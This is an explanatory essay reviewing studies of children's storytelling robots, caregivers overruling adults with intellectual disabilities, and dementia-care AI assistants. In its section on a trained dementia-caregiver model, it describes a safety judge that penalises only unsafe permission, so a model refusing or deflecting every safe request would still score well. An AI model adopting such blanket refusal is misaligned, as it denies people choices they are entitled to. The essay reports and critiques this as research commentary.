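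When the agent could not make sense of an answer, it said so and asked again. When the speech recogniser transcribed a child's description of a character as "It a lying", the agent asked, "Lion is a liar?" The child replied that Lion was friendly and funny. When the agent put soda in the story, another child objected, "I didn't say soda". The agent also recognised when children hadn't finished. After "scared and", it asked "Scared and.. what?", and after "first the bird" it told the child to go on.

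The scanned tokens helped because a bear token means a bear however the child pronounces the word. But even these signals could be wrong, as when one child scanned a yellow token by accident and asked to swap it, much as the girl who wanted to go outside had touched the toilet picture.

Choi and colleagues found that the agent worked all of a child's ideas into the story 90% of the time and some of them the other 10%. But they kept only transcripts, to protect the families' privacy. If the speech recogniser had transcribed a child's "pony" as "pirate" and the child hadn't corrected it, a story with a pirate would have been counted as including the child's idea.

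The children's answers also depended heavily on the question. Children added something 90% of the time when the agent asked what else the characters might do, every time when it asked why something had happened, and 37% of the time when it only asked whether they would like to add anything. The researchers reasonably see the specific questions as better at drawing out ideas, but the open question is more informative about what a child wants, because "Why did they follow the map?" assumes that the child has something to add. One child who turned down the open invitation said that the story was perfect.

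These children were older than most of those observed with Gabbo, and their task was more structured, so the comparison doesn't show that the same agent would respond well to a three-year-old offering it an imaginary present.

### When a child goes quiet

In *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026), ten children aged four to six had a storytelling robot at home for eight days. The robot told stories lasting a few minutes, each built around a word that the parents wanted the child to learn, and then asked questions. It waited up to ten seconds for a child to start answering. Once the child had started, it treated 1.5 seconds of silence as the end of the answer, even if the child had only paused to find a word.

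Antony and colleagues propose that future robots treat silence, rambling and interruptions as cues to change pace rather than as failures. A robot could ask an easier question, return to what had just happened in the story, supply part of the answer or give the child more time. It could use the child's gaze, hesitation and movement to judge whether they were thinking or had lost interest. The idea is sensible, but the researchers have not tested it, and a wrong guess about a silence could make things worse, because the extra time that helps a child who is thinking would bore one who has lost interest.

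Sometimes a child has already explained why she is silent. Four-year-old Sarah had just heard a story about an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with plenty of gumption. She told the robot ELLA to hold on, and not to go to sleep, while she fetched her own toy axolotl. ELLA asked her a question about the story anyway. When she ran back with the toy, it said it could see she was thinking about the axolotl's gumption. A system that understood "hold on" would not have had to guess why she was silent.

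Children interpret the robot's behaviour too. One day ELLA misheard four-year-old Andrew's request for another story and didn't tell him one. He said later that he didn't like talking to ELLA because "she doesn't want to talk to me". The researchers suggest that a robot should say when it is having trouble hearing, so that a child doesn't mistake a technical fault for rejection.

During ELLA's eight-day stay, parents noticed children speaking more slowly and clearly to help it understand, and on average the children used about one more word per turn in the second half. This may be good practice for the children, but it also means that a falling error rate could reflect their adapting to the machine. The study had no comparison group and was too short to show what would happen over months.

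### What a parent's explanation is worth

Parents often stepped in when ELLA and a child misunderstood each other, and Antony and colleagues call them "interaction translators". They repeated the robot's questions, coached answers, hushed siblings and explained the robot's behaviour to the child. When ELLA said goodbye even though six-year-old Helen had asked for another story, her parent gave her the kind but false explanation that the robot must be really tired. Parents can be just as quick to give a plausible explanation of what a child means.

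An assistant should therefore treat a parent's explanation as good evidence, but keep it separate from what the child said. If a boy asks for "bobo" and his father says that means his toy rabbit, the father is almost certainly right, because he has heard the word hundreds of times. If the father says the boy wants another story, he may be right, or he may want the boy occupied while he finishes cooking. In the ELLA families' diaries, parents prompted 34 sessions and children started 16. Sarah's parent said she grew bored and frustrated when she used it every day.

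When a parent explains which song or story a child wants, the assistant can act on the explanation and see what the child does. A child who gets the wrong song will usually object soon after it starts, whereas a prediction of whether a child will later be glad of a transplant may take years to check. If the child objects, the assistant should believe the child over the parent about which song was wanted.

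A parent who says "She wants to stop now" may mean that it is bedtime. The assistant should stop, because a parent can decide when play ends, but it shouldn't record that the girl lost interest. If it does, it may offer her fewer of the stories she was enjoying.

Software can't reliably infer what a child wants from speech if it can't tell who is speaking. Gabbo sometimes mistook parents for children, and ELLA could not distinguish speakers either. When ELLA asked six-year-old Susan what a character had achieved, an older sibling whispered the answer, Susan repeated it, and the robot praised her. Someone reading a log of the session would think Susan knew the answer, though she may only have heard it a second earlier.

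Some toys come with apps that offer "parental insights" into a child's development. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families on technology, warns that these insights are often inaccurate and tells parents to rely on watching and talking to the child instead.

### Labels and bans

The Cambridge researchers want regulators to limit how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, and to require clear privacy policies. They also want safety labels, which Goodacre suggests should list the toy's language model, training data and safeguards. They urge manufacturers to test toys with children before selling them, and parents to keep the toys in shared rooms.

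Some American lawmakers prefer to take the toys off the market. New York's governor signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in November, with fines of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*). The ban takes effect on 22 February 2027 and treats chatbot toys differently from toys that only play recorded lines (GeekRadar, 2026, *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February*). During the ban, a task force will study the toys' effects on development (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*). California's Senate voted 39 to 0 for a similar ban lasting until 2031, and in late August the bill was waiting in an Assembly committee.

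Lawmakers have mainly worried about privacy, emotional manipulation and unsuitable conversations. Hinduja (2026) accepts that the concern is well founded in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*. One teddy bear told testers where to find knives and matches. But he argues that a sales ban would leave researchers knowing as little in 2031 as they do now. This is only partly right, because scientists could still build toys for research, as they did with ELLA and *Tinker Tales*. A ban would make it harder to study what happens when a family buys a toy and the child lives with it for a year, which the short studies did not examine.

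Regulators could test whether a toy recognises refusal by asking 100 three-year-olds to make it stop in whatever way came naturally. They could then print on the box how many succeeded. If all 100 did, the true failure rate among similar children would probably be below 3%.

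## Studies of caregivers who speak for or overrule the person

An adult who depends on daily help can say what she wants and have her supporter carry on regardless, as Elias's toy did. The supporter usually understands her far better than a toy would, and often has a reason for carrying on. Researchers who film daily care can see how this happens, sometimes within a few seconds.

### Two knives

*Managing relational autonomy in interactions* (Dowling, Williams and colleagues, 2019) analyses about nine hours of video of nine English adults with intellectual disabilities and seven staff. It uses conversation analysis, which examines how each turn in a conversation responds to the one before.

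In one clip, a young woman called Katie is making a salad with Lola, who has been her personal assistant for three or four years. Lola offers her two knives, and Katie immediately leans forward and chooses one by touching it.

Lola doesn't hand over the knife Katie touched. She tells Katie that she has to look, "not just go eeny meeny meeny", treating the touch as a random pick. Then she holds the knives up again, asks which one Katie wants, and talks about going with the best. People seldom repeat a question after a satisfactory answer, so repeating it implies that Katie's answer was wrong, which leaves only the other knife to choose.

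Katie points to the smaller knife and says "That one". Lola immediately takes the other knife away. Katie adds a reason, "little one", and Lola says "right", much as a teacher would.

Anyone who saw only the last few seconds would record that Katie chose the small knife. Software that logged only her final answer would make the same mistake and might offer her small knives from then on. Her first touch was better evidence of what she wanted, though Lola may have been right that it was careless.

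Lola was teaching Katie to use sharp knives safely, and Dowling and colleagues accept that people who have chosen to learn something will be corrected. But Lola presented the lesson as a choice. In a pottery workshop, a support worker, Sally, handled a similar moment better. She asked Lyn what she would like to make, waited, and then, before Lyn could give a wrong answer, told her that it had to be round. When Lyn hesitated, Sally suggested a bowl, a plate or a vase. Lyn eventually said "A mug?", and Sally accepted this but left her free to change her mind after looking at the shapes. Lola could have said that the job needed a small knife, then asked Katie to find one or handed her one.

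Other choices are missed because nobody understands them. Paul was walking in a park behind two assistants and wanted to talk about going dancing on Sunday. One of them, Ann, replied that they danced on Mondays. When he tried again, she heard something like "thunder" and asked if he was going dancing in the thunder. This was a reasonable guess because the weather was uncertain, but Paul may have known about a plan for a day when Ann didn't work. "I told you," he said. Soon afterwards he hid, and the assistants had to look for him. Dowling and colleagues point out that people could see this as naughtiness and as a sign that he needs watching. A care record of that afternoon might well mention that he hid without mentioning that he had been trying to talk about dancing.

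These recordings can't show how often supporters overrule people, because the researchers picked six extracts to illustrate different patterns. All nine adults could speak, and the researchers had chosen settings where they expected people to have more control than usual.

### Choices that leave out "no"

Supporters can also steer a choice by deciding which options to offer. In *Staff perspectives on independence and collaborative practices in the IRIS intervention* (2025), a worker in a Swedish residential home explains that cleaning has to happen three days a week. A resident might say no if asked whether he wanted it, so staff ask whether he would like it at ten o'clock or at one. Letting him decide the time has some value, but a note that he chose one o'clock would make it look as if he had agreed to the cleaning, when staff had asked only about the time.

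There is a good argument for short lists of options. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) describes research in which parents narrowed the options for their adult children with intellectual disabilities, which made the children more comfortable and kept them from being overwhelmed. But a short list can still include "not today". If the cleaning can't wait, staff can say so first and then ask about the time.

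Many of these conflicts are about food. Dowling and colleagues cite a 2011 thesis by Jepson, who found that supporters advised and persuaded people about their decisions, so that healthy eating could take precedence over a person's first choice. English law allows unwise choices, but a supporter who says nothing while a man with diabetes eats a whole cake does not obviously respect him more than one who speaks up.

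Supporters don't apply nutritional standards consistently. In *Eating Well When Living With an Intellectual Disability* (2025), one carer admits that some colleagues "don't have brilliant diets", and another says that on a busy day you "slam in pizza and chips". A resident could be refused pudding on health grounds one day and given pizza the next because the staff were rushed.

Not all people with intellectual disabilities object to being overruled. Dowling and colleagues showed their clips to the Misfits, a theatre company of disabled actors, who made a training film in which an assistant refuses a woman a biscuit. The actors argued about it at length and concluded that an assistant sometimes needs to step in.

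### Why caregivers overrule people

Casey and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on everyday decisions by adults with intellectual disabilities, such as what to eat and whom to visit. Twenty-seven of the papers described what helps or hinders good support. The barrier reported most often, in eight papers, was that supporters underestimated the person or didn't listen. The aid reported most often, in six, was knowing the person well. These counts don't measure how much difference each factor makes.

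Relatives who redirected a choice usually did so to protect the person and because they were convinced they knew the person best. Paid staff tried harder to stay neutral, but they worried about safety and their employer's rules, and some faced disciplinary action for breaking those rules. Staff also had to deal with conflicts between relatives and residents, for instance when relatives wanted them to stop a resident from eating unhealthy food. But relatives were often the person's strongest advocates. In an Irish survey, people who lived at home had more opportunities to make their own decisions than people in residential care.

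One support worker in the review kept taking a client swimming although the client was reluctant. A doctor had recommended it, and the worker knew that this client usually resisted new things and came to enjoy them later. The client did come to enjoy swimming. A stranger would probably have stopped after his first refusal.

The story is good evidence that familiarity can help, but people are more likely to tell stories like this when the prediction comes true. If he had hated every visit, the worker might have kept predicting he would like the next one. She could guard against this by deciding beforehand how many visits to try and what would count as enjoyment, such as getting into the water without being led. After the last visit, she could offer him his swimming bag and something else he likes, and see which he takes.

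Kúld, Frielink and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages and disadvantages of self-determination support strategies*, asked about people whose signals are much harder to read. Their panel had 10 relatives and 13 professionals in the Netherlands who support people with severe or profound intellectual and multiple disabilities. These people may communicate through a sound or a tensed muscle. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants rate statements over several rounds and see the group's results between rounds. Interviews produced 79 statements about the advantages and disadvantages of ways to support people's choices, and the panel reached consensus on 72.

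Professionals and relatives agreed that misreading a choice can reduce someone's control over their life, that people often get to choose only from options others have selected, and that a person's choices can clash with the values of staff or relatives. Among professionals, 90% agreed that choosing can take a lot of the person's energy, but most relatives were neutral. Relatives were more inclined to blame a lack of time and staff, while most professionals were neutral about that.

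Caregivers can reasonably respond to a person's fatigue by offering a choice later or by not offering many in a row, but fatigue is a weak reason to set aside a choice the person has already made the effort to express.

The panel also warned that knowing someone's past preferences can make supporters cling to old habits and overlook new possibilities. Half of the relatives agreed at first, then two-thirds, and finally all. Some of this shift may be conformity, since they saw the group's most common answer between rounds. People with profound disabilities could not take part, so the consensus reflects only what supporters believe.

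A supporter's knowledge is most useful for interpreting a signal, such as a tensed arm that means "too cold". It deserves less trust when it contradicts a clear signal, because caregivers in the choice experiments often ranked preferences wrongly, even for people they knew well.

### How assistants for dementia care divide authority

Designers of software assistants for people with dementia must decide in advance what the software can do by itself, what needs a caregiver, and whose wishes to follow when the person and the caregiver disagree.

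*AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that people can talk to about their calendars and to-do lists. If a request is incomplete, the chatbot asks a follow-up question, and if "cancel my appointment" could refer to several entries, it reads out a numbered list. An explicit cancellation takes priority over everything else the user has said.

AI-Care takes facts about medicines and allergies from records that only caregivers can change. If a woman with a recorded nut allergy asks for a reminder to buy peanut butter, the system can block the reminder, which protects her if she has forgotten the allergy. If the record is wrong, she has to persuade a caregiver to correct it. Caregivers can also review a log of completed actions and change them, so a daughter could remove a lunch her mother had arranged.

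Four women with mild to moderate dementia, whose average age was 84, tried AI-Care. They used it for tasks the researchers had chosen, which were creating a to-do item, adding a calendar entry and checking their allergies. None of these tasks involved a request that a caregiver opposed. All four women wanted AI-Care added to the care platform they already used.

Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, designed a system in which a language model can propose actions but cannot authorise them. A separate program with fixed rules checks each proposed action *a*, and allows it only if

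*C*(*a*) × *R*(*a*) × *P*(*a*) × *Q*(*a*) = 1.

Each term is either one or zero. *C* is one if consent covers this purpose, *R* if the people involved have the right roles, *P* if any necessary approval exists, and *Q* if the data are good enough. A single zero blocks the action, however useful it might be. The estimated risk must also fall within the range set for that action. The system then ranks the remaining actions by expected benefit, harm, workload and uncertainty.

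The design treats consent and capacity as specific to one decision at one time. If a man agreed in March that the system could contact his son but withdrew his consent in May, the system will not contact the son and will use another route the care service has approved. The son doesn't gain authority by being available. The system can deliver an agreed reminder by itself but needs a named person's approval to share a summary of the man's situation. It can never change his medication or restrain him.

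These rules protect a man's wishes only if someone records them correctly. If a clinician notes in March that he can't decide about going out and nobody reviews the note, the system will still enforce it in August. Medda and Gong tested their design on 18 scripted situations, without patient data. It passed all 18, while a version without the rule-checking program passed 13 and made five forbidden calls. Medda and Gong wrote both the rules and the tests, so the result shows that the software follows its rules but not that the rules suit people with dementia.

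For *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 family carers, professional carers and other practitioners about a possible home robot. Ten wanted caregivers involved when there was a safety risk or the situation was uncertain, and six wanted the robot to notify them directly. Eight said nights were a particular problem. One carer suggested the robot could tell the person with dementia that it was dark and not yet time to get up.

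The carers also described deliberately not correcting people, because correction could upset them and often didn't last. One professional carer thought that people might accept a correction more easily from a computer than from carers, who irritate them by constantly correcting them. That may be true, but the researchers interviewed nobody with dementia and acknowledge that people with dementia may see things differently.

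In *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI*, Lai, Black and colleagues (2025) let caregivers control the questions that a person with dementia is asked after a reminder. If the reminder was to brush their teeth, GPT-4 drafts a question such as "Are your teeth clean?", and the caregiver approves or rewrites it. GPT-4 then rates the answer as a high, medium or low concern. Missing a meal can be a high concern, but missing a hobby or a social event is usually a low one. These priorities suit a caregiver who wants to know when to worry, but the person with dementia may care more about choir practice than about one missed lunch. Lai and colleagues tested the idea on 64 old reminders, with answers that GPT-4 had made up.

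People with dementia have tried only one of these four designs, AI-Care, and nobody has yet tested any of the four on a serious disagreement between a person and a caregiver.

### When training penalises agreement

A developer can also build caregiver override into a model without writing a visible rule. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a language model to act as a dementia caregiver, with a second model playing the patient. The caregiver model went through each of 1,000 situations ten times, and training made the replies from its better conversations more likely.

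After every turn, the method checks whether the simulated patient's distress and resistance have fallen. At the end, a third model scores progress on the care task, the caregiver's manner and the patient's final state. Each of these five measures is turned into a rank between −1 and 1 by comparing the ten attempts, and the ranks add up to a performance score *S* between −5 and 5. A separate safety judge, also a language model, sets *c* to 1 if it finds a serious violation and to 0 otherwise. Each turn then receives

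*A* = (1 − *c*)*S* − 16*c*.

A conversation that ranks last on everything gets −5, but one with a single violation gets −16 on every turn, however well the rest of it went.

The judge checks for four kinds of violation, including giving permission for something unsafe, agreeing with an unsafe plan, and coercing a patient who is already upset. In its instructions' example of unsafe permission, a patient with documented sundowning (confusion that worsens towards evening) asks at 11 pm whether he can go outside, and the caregiver answers "sure, go ahead". If someone at risk of falling or wandering says that he is walking to the shop, the caregiver must not agree "without offering accompaniment or redirection".

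Training turns these examples into a tendency in the model's behavior. A nurse can read one of Medda and Gong's rules and ask for a change, but she can't find the 11 pm example by looking at the trained model. The model might also apply that tendency to a man who has always walked his dog at that hour.

There is a strong argument for the default. Suppose a walk alone at night ends in serious harm one time in 50, and serious harm is 500 times as bad as missing a walk. Letting the man go alone is then as bad on average as missing ten walks, while keeping him in is as bad as missing one. Going alone is the better choice only if the risk is below one in 500. The judge also allows the caregiver considerable freedom, including offering to go with him. Violations also became rarer. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored the final tests, found them in 2.1% of conversations, compared with 7.6% for the best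 earlier training method and 22.4% for the original model.

The argument against it is that the judge counts mistakes in only one direction, since none of the four violations covers a calm refusal of something safe. A caregiver model that never let anybody out would pass, as long as it did nothing else unsafe and did not bully people who were upset. The printed instructions also give the judge only the conversation, so it can't check records that nobody mentions. They don't include a check of whether the patient has the capacity to decide for himself.

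The other scores partly make up for this. A patient counts as distressed if he cries, asks to be left alone, lowers his head or stares blankly. The caregiver can earn full marks for progress by postponing a task to a specific time, if the patient accepts. But the tasks are ones such as taking medicine, washing and going to bed, so progress usually means progress towards what the caregiver wants. An explicit refusal at the end scores zero for cooperation and acceptance scores two, but a man who forgets about his walk because the caregiver distracted him looks much like one who has changed his mind.

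Models also have difficulty judging where persuasion becomes coercion. When two models checked 2,000 conversations for violations, they disagreed about 47, mostly because one classified as firm redirection what the other classified as coercive pressure. A violation rate of 2.1% would be 42 conversations, so the classification of these borderline cases could change the measured rate considerably.

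All the patients were simulated. Experts found them fairly realistic, but Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* that an agent may do well with simulated patients and fail in real care. Song and colleagues offer their model as a practice partner for caregiving students and say it is not for clinical use. Students who practice with it could also learn its habits.

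Penalizing plain permission at 11 pm is reasonable when the risk is real. Developers should give the judge the care record and count refusing or deflecting a safe request as a fifth violation. They would then have to collect examples of safe requests, preferably with help from people with dementia.

### A man at the door

Suppose Arthur, who is 80 and has moderate dementia, stands at his front door in his coat at 11 pm and says, "I'm going out." He worked nights as a baker for thirty years. He got lost after dark twice last winter. His wife, Jean, is asleep upstairs, and a voice assistant in the hall can tell when someone approaches the door.

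The assistant should first ask where he is going and give him plenty of time to answer. If he says "I'm late for work", he may be confused about the time. If he says "I want some air", opening a window might be enough, and anyone might want that on a warm night. Asking "Shall we get you back to bed?" would ignore what he had just said he wanted.

Next, it can give a reason and then offer an alternative, as Sally did with the clay. It could tell him that it is dark and the pavement is icy, then ask whether he would like to sit in the porch or have Jean walk with him. He can still say no to both. If he goes to the porch and seems content, he probably wanted air.

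Delaying a request risks refusing it without saying so. If the assistant suggests a cup of tea first, Arthur may have forgotten about going out by the time he finishes it, and it may be unclear whether his wish passed or the assistant in effect refused him. The assistant can reduce this problem by mentioning the walk again at breakfast, when he could go safely.

If Arthur reaches for the door handle, the assistant should alert Jean. Ideally, the couple agreed to this while he could still understand it. But if the assistant wakes her whenever he comes near the door, and he tries to leave only one time in 20, she will get up for nothing the other 19 times and may soon turn the alerts off or lock him in.

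The assistant can also refuse to help. It might say, "I won't open the door, because you got lost last time, but I'm waking Jean." This is better than telling him that the door is broken, because he can argue with a true reason. But Medda and Gong's system could never lock him in, since they forbid software to restrain anyone, and the law sets conditions on when even Jean may do so.

Whatever happens, the assistant should record his objection in his own words. A note such as "23:04, coat on, wanted air, refused the porch, walked to the corner with Jean, then slept" is far more useful than "agitated, redirected". If the notes show that he asks for air most nights, Jean could take him for a walk at nine. If he then stays in bed at eleven, he probably wanted the walk. If he still comes down in his coat and says he is late for work, she should try something else, such as letting him knead dough.
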